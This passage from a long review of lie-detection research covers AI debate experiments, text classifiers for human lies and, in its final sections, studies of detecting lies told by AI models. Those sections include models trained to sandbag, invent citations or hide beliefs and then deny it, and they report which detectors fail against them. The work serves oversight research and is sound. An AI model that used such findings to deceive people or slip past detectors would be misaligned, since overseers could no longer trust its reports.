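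The winner of the first game had trusted a liar. In the second game, a beginner called Max had stronger advisers but lost. With time running out, a liar called Blake urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook and lost his queen. Afterwards, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

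Commenters disagreed about what the games had tested. Max had misunderstood chess notation and made at least one move by accident, which Zane considered a flaw in the experiment. One commenter replied that people who take advice from AI will also be confused, and that preventing such mistakes is part of an honest adviser's job. Another pointed out that a chess player can see how earlier advice turned out, which makes liars easier to spot than when someone makes a single decision. A third argued that advisers who are much stronger than the player can appeal only to general principles, which liars can do just as well. The second game partly supports this argument, because the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead.

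Zane organised only two games, and one win in two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Neither game was played without advisers or with only honest ones, so the harm the liars did cannot be measured.

*AI debate* describes a simpler version, in which a chess player wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs that disagreed about a single move. All three readers who answered the first puzzle chose the dishonest AI's move, although the two moves were close in strength. In the second puzzle, a reader who could question both AIs trusted the dishonest one with 75% confidence and chose a move that turned a good position into a bad one. The reader had checked some of the dishonest AI's claims with the honest one, but never asked it about the pawn capture that refuted the move. The honest AI could not raise the capture itself, because the AIs answered only the questions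 put to them and did not respond to each other.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a person or a weaker AI. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and defended opposing answers for three rounds, while the judge saw only the question, the answers and the arguments. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that defended the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call "consultancy".

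The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Judges knew to trust only verified quotations.

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. The model judge was GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One persuader | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

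The human judges did almost as well as people in an earlier study who could read the stories, and who scored 89% on hard questions. Questioning the debaters during the debate did not affect the human judges' accuracy.

Comparing two speakers is easier than judging one, even if the speakers never answer each other. In the bell-curve model used for the polygraph, a judge who is right 78% of the time about one persuader would be right about 86% of the time after hearing two, one for each answer. Most of people's improvement from 78% to 88% could therefore come from hearing both sides. The same calculation predicts only 56% for the AI judge, far below its actual 76%, possibly because it accepted almost anything a single persuader told it. A judge can't believe both speakers when they contradict each other, so debate may help partly by removing this truth bias.

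Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by having another model pick the best of several drafts. Doing the same for persuaders who argued alone made judges less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, but the debaters were not very good liars. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer.

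### How much the verified quotations contributed

The judge can rely on a verified quotation whoever presents it, as with the fingerprints in the shop theft. But the quotation proves only that the words appear in the story. A debater can still mislead the judge by leaving out the next sentence, and then the judge needs an opponent who has also read the story and can quote what is missing.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. With a single persuader, the most common mistake was failing to get a dishonest persuader to reveal the key quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in an earlier experiment arose in a similar way, because the persuader obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, the most common cause of error was an honest debater who argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, so an opponent is useful only if they find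 the right evidence.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much quotations helped, using a model as the judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue, which helped the liar. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

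### Debates without hidden evidence

Results have been mixed when debaters had no private text to quote from. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. A 2024 study found that when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate worked better than a single persuader, though people improved less than in Carro's own experiment.

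That experiment used 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy. Nobody verified the debaters' claims.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single persuader it reached about 50%. However, replacing their first answers with coin tosses would also have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. The percentages imply that only 92 people were in the debate group, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Including people who read a debate before a group discussion brings accuracy to about 61%, which is better evidence of a small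 benefit but still far below the 88% in Khan's experiment. The lack of verified quotations is one likely reason, though Khan's judges had also been trained and selected.

The single-persuader result is consistent with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In its experiments, when people were unsure of the answer, AI models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. But confidence protected people poorly overall, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

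Debate sometimes made AI judges worse. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had little to learn from the honest debater and could still be misled by the dishonest one.

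More judges did not necessarily help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In discussions among identical judges, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Groups of people did best when members voted separately and more confident votes counted for more, which raised the groups' accuracy from 46% to 65%.

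### An opponent who shows the judge where to look

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and argue for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, so it had something to check when deciding whether the solution was right. Neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the experiment tested whether the judge caught mistakes, not lies.

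Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims.

In the successful pairings, when judges reached the right verdict after a debate, they had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did so 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% with one. With the critic, it had started summarising the disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule, and the better judges were also more capable overall.

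The critic's first message provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. A judge can check a specific objection, such as an input that makes the program fail, without hearing a reply. In the second chess puzzle, a single message pointing out the pawn capture could have helped in the same way if the reader had been able to follow the moves.

### A liar who competes for attention

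In many disputes, neither side can show its evidence. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) examined an extreme case across seven studies with 802 participants. In each of 20 rounds, the participant, or "client", chose one of two computerised advisers to place a bet on black or white. Both advisers then saw the same evidence about which colour was likelier. The client saw both recommendations and the result, but not the evidence.

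One adviser always reported the evidence honestly. The other was honest when the client had chosen it, but when the client had ignored that adviser and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence.

To see why this might work, suppose that a client gives each adviser a weight *w*, follows the one with the larger weight, and updates the weights after each round:

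new weight of adviser 1 = *w*₁*c*₁² / (*w*₁*c*₁² + *w*₂*c*₂²)

Here *c* is the probability that an adviser gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8 and correctly reports a 55% chance of black. If the ignored adviser reports the same, the weights don't change and the client keeps ignoring it. If it instead claims to be certain of white and white comes up, which has a 45% chance of happening, its weight jumps from 0.2 to about 0.55 and the client switches to it. If black comes up, its weight falls to zero and the client will never choose it again. This gamble therefore makes most sense near the end of the game, when an ignored adviser has little future influence to lose. In the experiments, the adviser told less extreme lies, which reduced its weight less when they turned out wrong, and it avoided contradicting strong evidence.

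Real clients behaved much as the model predicts. They were most likely to switch when they lost a bet and the ignored adviser had disagreed with the chosen one. In six of the seven studies, clients increasingly preferred the strategic adviser over the rounds. The trend in the seventh was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Groups of five who voted and pairs who discussed their choice also came to prefer the strategic adviser.

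The strategic adviser told the truth whenever clients chose it, so their expected winnings were the same with either adviser. Kurvers and colleagues therefore showed that lying can win influence, but not that clients lose money by following the liar. An adviser who started lying after winning the client's trust, as aphyer planned to do, could do much more harm.

Clients would learn very little about which adviser is honest by checking the result of each bet. If the evidence favours one colour by 55% to 45%, the honest adviser will be wrong in 45% of their disagreements. The honest adviser would need about 270 disagreements to have a 95% chance of having been right more often. A client who could see the evidence would recognise the first lie.

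## Software that judges human statements

Researchers have built thousands of programs that label statements as lies or truths, and most look only at the words. Those that do can't use fingerprints or a third party's account to check a story, but they can learn from far more examples than a person could read.

### How a text classifier is built and tested

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here lies and truths. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues built one in the usual way for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024).

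The researchers first collected statements they knew to be true or false. They asked 986 people to describe something they intended to do the following weekend. Each person then read four other people's plans, said which ones they were not going to carry out themselves, and wrote a statement falsely claiming that they planned to do one of those. The writer earned £2 if a later reader believed the false statement. After discarding unusable answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements, half of them false.

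A computer can only learn from text that has been turned into numbers. Simple methods count names, pronouns or total words. Newer ones use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Von Schenk and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google that produces embeddings.

The program then adjusts its calculations until its verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. It could do this just by memorising the examples, so researchers have to test it on statements it was not trained on. Von Schenk and colleagues divided their statements into five parts, trained the program on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used as the test, a procedure called cross-validation.

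One classifier caught 81% of the lies but also called 47% of the true statements lies, for an accuracy of 67%. It was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to flag a lie as a true statement, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If only 5% of statements were lies, about 8% of its accusations would be right.

A weakness of cross-validation is that the test statements come from the same task as the training statements. Here, everyone wrote the true statement first, so the program may have learned differences between first and second answers that have nothing to do with lying. Testing it on statements from a different study would help expose this.

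### Results from 25 years of research

In October 2026, Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports on 6,136 classifiers. They could pool the results of 3,653 classifiers, tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), compared with 54% for the people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments. If a classifier with this accuracy made errors equally often on lies and truths, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.9, and about 13% of its accusations would be right when 5% of statements were lies.

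Researchers had tested only 24% of the classifiers on a separate dataset, where accuracy was on average 4.7 percentage points lower than in cross-validation. Some did no better than chance, such as those trained on false opinions and tested on false intentions. An insurer or police force would always use a classifier on new material, so the separate tests are the better guide. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model paraphrase statements to change a classifier's verdict, and found that rewording can also mislead these programs.

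Loconte and colleagues also examined how researchers knew which statements were lies. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used fully verifiable statements, such as descriptions of a video or accounts of a mock crime. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check whether they had obeyed. People told to invent a story often borrow from their own experiences, and people telling the truth sometimes add false details.

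Another 75 reports inferred the labels, for example from court decisions or human readers' impressions. If the readers are right 54% of the time, a classifier that learns to agree with them perfectly will also be right 54% of the time, even though its reported accuracy will be 100%. Software trained on polygraph examiners' verdicts has the same problem.

The distortion from weak labels is hard to estimate. After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues' analysis predicts an accuracy of 82% with verifiable labels and 88% with unverified instructions to lie. The 13% it predicts for the weakest labels can't be taken literally, because reversing the classifier's verdicts would then give 87% accuracy. Almost all of those labels came from one kind of online data, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the data.

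### When one class is much larger

Many datasets contain far more truths than lies, or the reverse, but classifiers made little use of this imbalance. When 60% of statements belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 77%, compared with 60% for a program that always names the larger class. When 90% belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that such a program would score. The two methods are predicted to be equally accurate when the larger class makes up about 82% of the statements.

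Classifiers can still be useful when lies are rare, even if they are less accurate than believing every statement. Suppose that 10% of statements are lies, and that a classifier catches 74% of them and clears 85% of the truths. Its accuracy is about 84%, while someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time but catches no lies. About 35% of the classifier's accusations are right, compared with 10% of accusations made at random. This would help an investigator choose which insurance claims to check first, although most of the claims it flagged would be honest.

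### Is there a ceiling at 75%?

Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70–75% that current research methods are unlikely to raise. They point out that very different approaches fall in this range. Trained people who analyse the content of statements are right about 70% of the time, and interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%. They also argue that 25 years of progress in computing have barely helped. The table shows their accuracy estimates for different methods, adjusted for other differences between the studies. Most are higher than 74.4%, partly because they reflect the unequal mix of lies and truths in the actual datasets.

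| Choice of method | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts of linguistic features | 78.0% |
| Embeddings | 79.5% |
| Traditional statistical models | 79.9% |
| Language models of the BERT type | 83.4% |
| Large language models, such as GPT-4.5 | 78.7% |
| Data from experiments done in person | 62.0% |
| Data from online experiments | 80.5% |

The average can't be a ceiling, because many studies are above it. Almost all the variation in accuracy between studies (99.6%) comes from real differences between them rather than chance. If those differences follow a bell curve on the scale that Loconte and colleagues used, about two thirds of studies have a true accuracy between 54% and 88%, and nearly half are above 75%.

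Some of the high scores probably measure something other than lying. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, with genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier can do well on these by recognising which group wrote a review. Loconte and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, the studies above 75% don't refute a ceiling, but the 74.4% average is also less meaningful, since it depends on which datasets researchers happened to reuse. Its closeness to the 70% and 71% from other methods could be partly a coincidence.

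The evidence that better software doesn't help is also limited. The figure for large language models comes from only 12 reports, and the review covered work published up to the end of 2025. In most cases the researchers asked the model for a verdict without training it on examples of lies. These results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do with proper training.

The dataset seems to matter more than the program. After Loconte and colleagues adjusted for methods, differences between datasets accounted for 87% of the remaining variation. There may well be limits to what anyone can infer from a statement's wording, but they probably vary with the kind of statement. A good way to test this would be to train classifiers on more and more statements with verified labels and see whether accuracy stops rising. For now, 70–75% accuracy is better read as typical performance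 than as a maximum.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

People can ask a language model to judge a statement without first training it for the task. In *Generative AI are more truth-biased than humans*, a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock, GPT-3.5, when asked a neutral question, called more than 99% of statements truthful and caught about 1% of the lies.

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked whether this truth bias is weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half fake, and asked for a verdict in three ways. They mainly compared pairs of models from the same developer. The table shows the share of reviews that each model judged honest.

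| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 91% | o3: 54.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 67% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 45% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 55% | R1: 79% |
| Average | 71% | 59% |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth bias. The reasoning models did show less of it on average, but DeepSeek's was much more trusting than its ordinary model. With only three pairs of models, differences in how the companies trained them could explain the result as easily as reasoning does. They also suggest a link with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, but their experiment can't test this because the user expressed no opinion about the reviews.

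The best result came from o3. When the question mentioned that a review might be deceptive, o3 correctly identified 75% of the fake reviews and 74% of the genuine ones, an overall accuracy of 74.5%. With the neutral question its accuracy was 67%, though with 200 reviews that difference could be due to chance. The higher figure matches the average trained classifier, but it was measured on the same kind of hotel reviews, with the same difference between the two groups of writers.

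### Giving the model a theory of deception

Language models might do better if they knew what to look for. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models the main principles of seven theories, one theory at a time. The models judged 700 statements from five datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews from Levine's trivia game. In half of the trials, a search program also picked out six relevant passages from the theory's main publications and added them to the question. Levine proposed one of the theories but took no part in building the system or calculating the results.

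The passages barely changed accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The theory given to the model had a much larger effect, mainly on how often it judged people truthful. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Theory | Judged honest | Accuracy | Truths cleared | Lies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 32% | 55% | 39% | 78% | 59% |
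| Details and complications | 47% | 59% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Ekman's leakage theory | 56% | 53% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | 58% | 53% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 59% | 51% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| Information manipulation theory | 68% | 53% | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 58% | 89% | 13% | 51% |

A model given the theory that liars avoid checkable details judged most statements deceptive, and a model given the theory that most communication is honest judged nearly all of them honest. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory mostly gives the model a default answer for when it can't tell lies from truth. Similarly, changing the threshold on a polygraph catches more liars only by failing more honest people.

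About 59.4% of the 700 statements were true, so someone who believed everything would have been right more often than a model using any of the theories. The majority of true statements also explains why truth-default theory ranks second in accuracy, although its balanced accuracy is close to chance. In one of the trivia-game sets, 94 of the 112 students were honest, which favored the more trusting models. This is largely why accuracy on that set ranged from about 29% to 74%, depending on the theory.

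The verifiability approach and the theory of details and complications improved detection a little. Both concern the content of a statement, whereas leakage theory and four-factor theory rely heavily on behaviour, such as facial expressions, that a transcript doesn't show. The theory of details and complications predicts that honest accounts contain more detail and more complications. Most of the improvement came from the hotel reviews, where accuracy with the two theories about content reached 71–72% without the added passages. On opinions about friends, accuracy with the theory of details and complications was only about 52%.

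### The judge that scored 94%

*Lie detection and language models*, an August 2026 blog post by Philosophy bear, reports up to 94% accuracy in distinguishing honest from dishonest opinions about other people. The opinions come from a database in which 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, both honestly and while pretending to feel the opposite. People who watched videos of the descriptions were right 51.8% of the time.

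Philosophy bear used a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a text, rather than asking the model for its opinion. A small statistical model learned from labelled examples which patterns of activations went with false statements. The language model was Ministral-3-8B, which is much smaller than the leading ones.

The accuracy depended on how much the judge had to work with:

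| What the judge had | Correct |
|---|---|
| One statement | 238 of 318 (74.8%) |
| Two statements by the same speaker, one of them false | 139 of 159 (87.4%) |
| The same two, plus the speaker's other two statements with their labels | 149 of 158 (94.3%) |

With one statement, the judge was right about as often as the average classifier. Picking the lie from a pair of statements by the same speaker is easier, just as judging two opposing debaters is easier than judging one. By the same bell-curve calculation, a judge who is right about single statements 74.8% of the time would pick the lie from such a pair about 83% of the time with no extra skill. The rest of the rise to 87.4% could come from chance or from comparing a speaker with themselves, which removes differences in how people normally talk.

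Philosophy bear argues that investigators can often get statements from a suspect that they already know to be true or false. That seems reasonable, and a record of how someone talks when lying could be very useful. But an investigator would rarely have two statements on the same subject and know that exactly one was a lie. Philosophy bear also calls the 94% figure provisional, because information about the right answers may have leaked into the test.

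The method probably doesn't detect lying as such. The pattern that separated true from false praise was unrelated, or even slightly opposed, to the one that separated true from false criticism. Philosophy bear concludes that the judge was detecting how the speaker really felt about the person. That would show whether praise is sincere, but it wouldn't help with a factual claim, such as whether someone took the 9:15 train.

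For comparison, Philosophy bear asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, to judge the same pairs. It judged 110 of the 159 correctly (69%), which in the bell-curve model corresponds to about 64% on single statements. That is better than the older models did in Markowitz and Levine's study, though the questions were different. The comparison also suggests that a language model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use when asked for a verdict.

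### Whether people follow the machine's verdict

Courts and police forces are unlikely to let a program decide alone whether someone is lying, so its value depends on what people do with its verdicts. Von Schenk and colleagues studied this by showing each of 2,040 people one statement about somebody's weekend plans. The participants knew that half of the statements were lies. They earned £0.50 for a correct judgement, but an accusation could cost the statement's author a bonus.

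One group judged without help, and another always saw the classifier's verdict. A third group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and about one in three people in it did. Each group had 510 people. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Accused the author | Liars accused | Honest authors accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 19% | 40 of 255 | 58 of 255 | 46% |
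| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 94 of 255 | 61 of 255 | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 83 of 255 | 79 of 255 | 51% |
| Classifier alone | 64% | 206 of 255 | 120 of 255 | 67% |

People who judged without help accused only 19% of authors, even though they knew that half were lying. Truth bias could explain this, but some people may have suspected a lie and not wanted to take the author's money.

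When everyone saw the classifier's verdict, people accused more than twice as many liars and hardly any more honest authors. They accepted 87% of its "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the classifier, which was right 67% of the time, but they would also have accused 120 honest authors instead of 61. Someone who cares more about protecting honest people than about catching liars could reasonably prefer the cautious human judges.

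People who bought the verdict followed it much more closely. They accused 58% of authors overall, and 85% of those the classifier labeled liars. To check whether accusatory people are more likely to buy a lie detector, von Schenk and colleagues ran a fourth group in which people could ask for the verdict but never received it. Those who asked accused 28% of authors and the rest accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdict itself therefore seems to have caused most of the extra accusations.

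Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to accuse someone when they can shift responsibility to a machine. But they also found that people were more likely to buy the classifier's verdict if they thought it was better than they were at detecting lies, while how guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation made no clear difference. Many buyers may therefore have simply believed the classifier.

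People may be especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people a fictitious AI's verdicts and its confidence in each one. Participants learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and they followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they moved away from it, particularly when it was an accusation. This may be partly because a cautious answer is further from "certainly a lie" than from "probably a lie". Even so, human involvement either made no difference to the AI's performance or made it worse. Participants' overestimates of their own ability to detect lies explained some of their resistance.

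### Showing the verdict before the statement

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) suggest in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* that people ignore a machine's advice partly because it comes too late. They used *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The contestants talk first and nearly always promise to split, but 46% steal.

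People who watched these conversations predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. A program that used the contestants' faces, voices, words and ages, along with the size of the prize, was right 65.6% of the time on conversations not used to train it. Age and prize size were among its most useful inputs. Younger contestants stole more often, so part of the program's advantage came from identifying who tends to steal rather than from recognising lies.

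In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 videos of conversations. Some saw flags on four of the videos. Two flags marked the contestant as very likely to steal, and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were right, though the viewers didn't know how reliable the flags were.

| | No flags | Flag after the video | Flag before the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers' estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" flag | 37% | 36% | 27% |
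| Viewers' estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" flag | 44% | 53% | 65% |
| Accuracy on these videos | 52% | 55% | 64% |

The first column shows how viewers without flags judged the same videos. Flags had a much larger effect when people saw them before watching. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who have already formed an opinion tend to stick to it. Of those who saw the flag afterwards, 40% reported relying only on their own judgement. Viewers who saw the flag first spent about as long on each video as the others, so they were not just using it to save effort. They were also about three points more accurate on videos without flags, apparently by chance, so the real benefit of seeing the flag first is probably a little smaller than the table shows.

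Timing could help to explain why people made a classifier less accurate in a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy review. People read a statement before they saw the classifier's verdict. The classifier alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance after people adjusted or overruled its verdicts.

Showing viewers the program's verdict first gives it more influence, whether or not it is right. Across all the test conversations, in which nearly half of the contestants stole, the program's "very likely to steal" warnings were right 64% of the time. If only 5% of contestants stole and the program made errors at the same rates, about one warning in ten would be right. Viewers who saw those warnings first would then be more likely to distrust honest people.

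## Detecting lies told by AI models

When an AI model gives a false answer, it may be making a mistake. It is lying only if it believes the opposite of what it says, which is hard to establish. In a mock theft, researchers can be confident that the thief remembers taking the money. But suppose a company trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. Or the training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce "green" as a reflex, with no belief involved. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this example to explain why earlier tests of AI lie detectors are hard to interpret.

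Researchers usually measure a model's belief by asking it the same question several times with no reason to lie. If the answers agree, researchers treat that answer as the model's belief and count a contrary answer given under pressure as a lie. This assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might temporarily believe the conspiracy, in which case it would not be lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore count a statement as a lie only if the model knows, during that conversation, that the statement is false.

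The resulting labels often need correcting. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had GPT-5 review each suspected lie with the full record of how they had produced it, and about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues had a model check some multiple-choice questions from Liars' Bench, a public test set released in 2025. The model disputed the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies. If the official answer is wrong, a response that contradicts it may be truthful.

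Testing a lie detector on AI models is also circular in a way that better labelling can't fix. Any method that proves a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detector, so a test set can include only lies that some method has already exposed, just as a record based on confessions misses the lies nobody confessed to.

### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. They used seven behaviours and two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, but dropped one combination because the resulting model did not lie consistently enough. Some models assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, invented academic citations or subtly promoted themselves.

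To create each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under those instructions. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the responses. The researchers then trained the base model on them with the instructions removed, so that it would show the behaviour without being instructed to.

They checked the models' beliefs in two ways. First, they read the reasoning that each model writes before its answer, and discarded any response in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. In one example, the model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

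Reasoning of this kind could be another trained habit, so the second check used tasks unlike the training tasks. The researchers asked the gender models to translate sentences into French, where verb forms can depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the gender they had been taught in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, including some disguised as word puzzles. By comparison, an earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

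This is good evidence for the gender and maths models, but they make up only six of the 13. For the other seven, the only evidence of belief is the written reasoning.

### The four detectors

The first detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not any instructions to lie. It rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied, and a rating of 8 or higher counts as an accusation.

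The second method asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions instead of examining the suspicious answer directly. It records how much more probable the model makes "yes" than "no" for each question, and a simple classifier then looks for patterns in these numbers that tend to follow a lie. *How to catch an AI liar* introduced this method in 2023, training the classifier on lies by GPT-3.5 and finding that it also worked on other models.

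The remaining two are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, as Philosophy bear's method does. The Apollo probe learns how activations differ between a model told to be honest and one told to deceive, then averages its readings over the words of an answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations as the model answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message, and these matter more than the answer itself.

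For every detector except the judge, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of responses to ordinary requests.

### Prompted lies were much easier to detect

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on 31 openly available models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, instructed to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions. The table compares the detectors' balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) on these models with that on the 13 trained models. The judge's median for prompted lies is calculated from its published scores.

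| Detector | Prompted lies, median | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.82 | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.84 | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.81 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. On the trained models, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions performed close to chance. Both also performed close to chance when the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 in that test, so its lower score on the trained models is probably due to the training.

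Part of the Apollo probe's failure came from its threshold. Its AUROC, the same accuracy index used for the polygraph, was 0.75. In the bell-curve model, a well-placed threshold would give it a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 instead of 0.52. But to place the threshold well, an auditor must already have examples of the model's lies.

The judge scored 0.82 partly because of how the researchers checked beliefs. They discarded every response whose reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief, then gave the judge the reasoning from the remaining responses, so the test excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning. The judge did poorly on prompted lies by some older models that don't write out their reasoning, scoring 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.59 and 0.60 on two Gemma 3 models.

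### If one answer in a hundred is a lie

Suppose a company checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, with a judge that correctly classifies 82% of lies and 82% of honest answers. The judge will catch 82 lies but also flag 1,782 honest answers as lies, so only about 4% of its accusations will be correct.

A judge with the same balanced accuracy of 0.82 could be much more useful if it caught 65% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers. Given 100 lies and 9,900 honest answers, it would catch 65 lies and raise 99 false alarms, so about 40% of its accusations would be correct. Anyone who wants to use a detector therefore needs to know both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

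These rates can depend heavily on how the detection threshold is set. The 2025 study that introduced the Apollo probe reported a hit rate of at least 96% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the study's published code set the threshold differently from the method described in the paper. When they corrected this, the hit rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it has no particular hidden goal. A detector could still be useful as one of an auditor's tools, even if it detects something that often accompanies lying rather than lying itself.

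### The Aletheia's Quest competition

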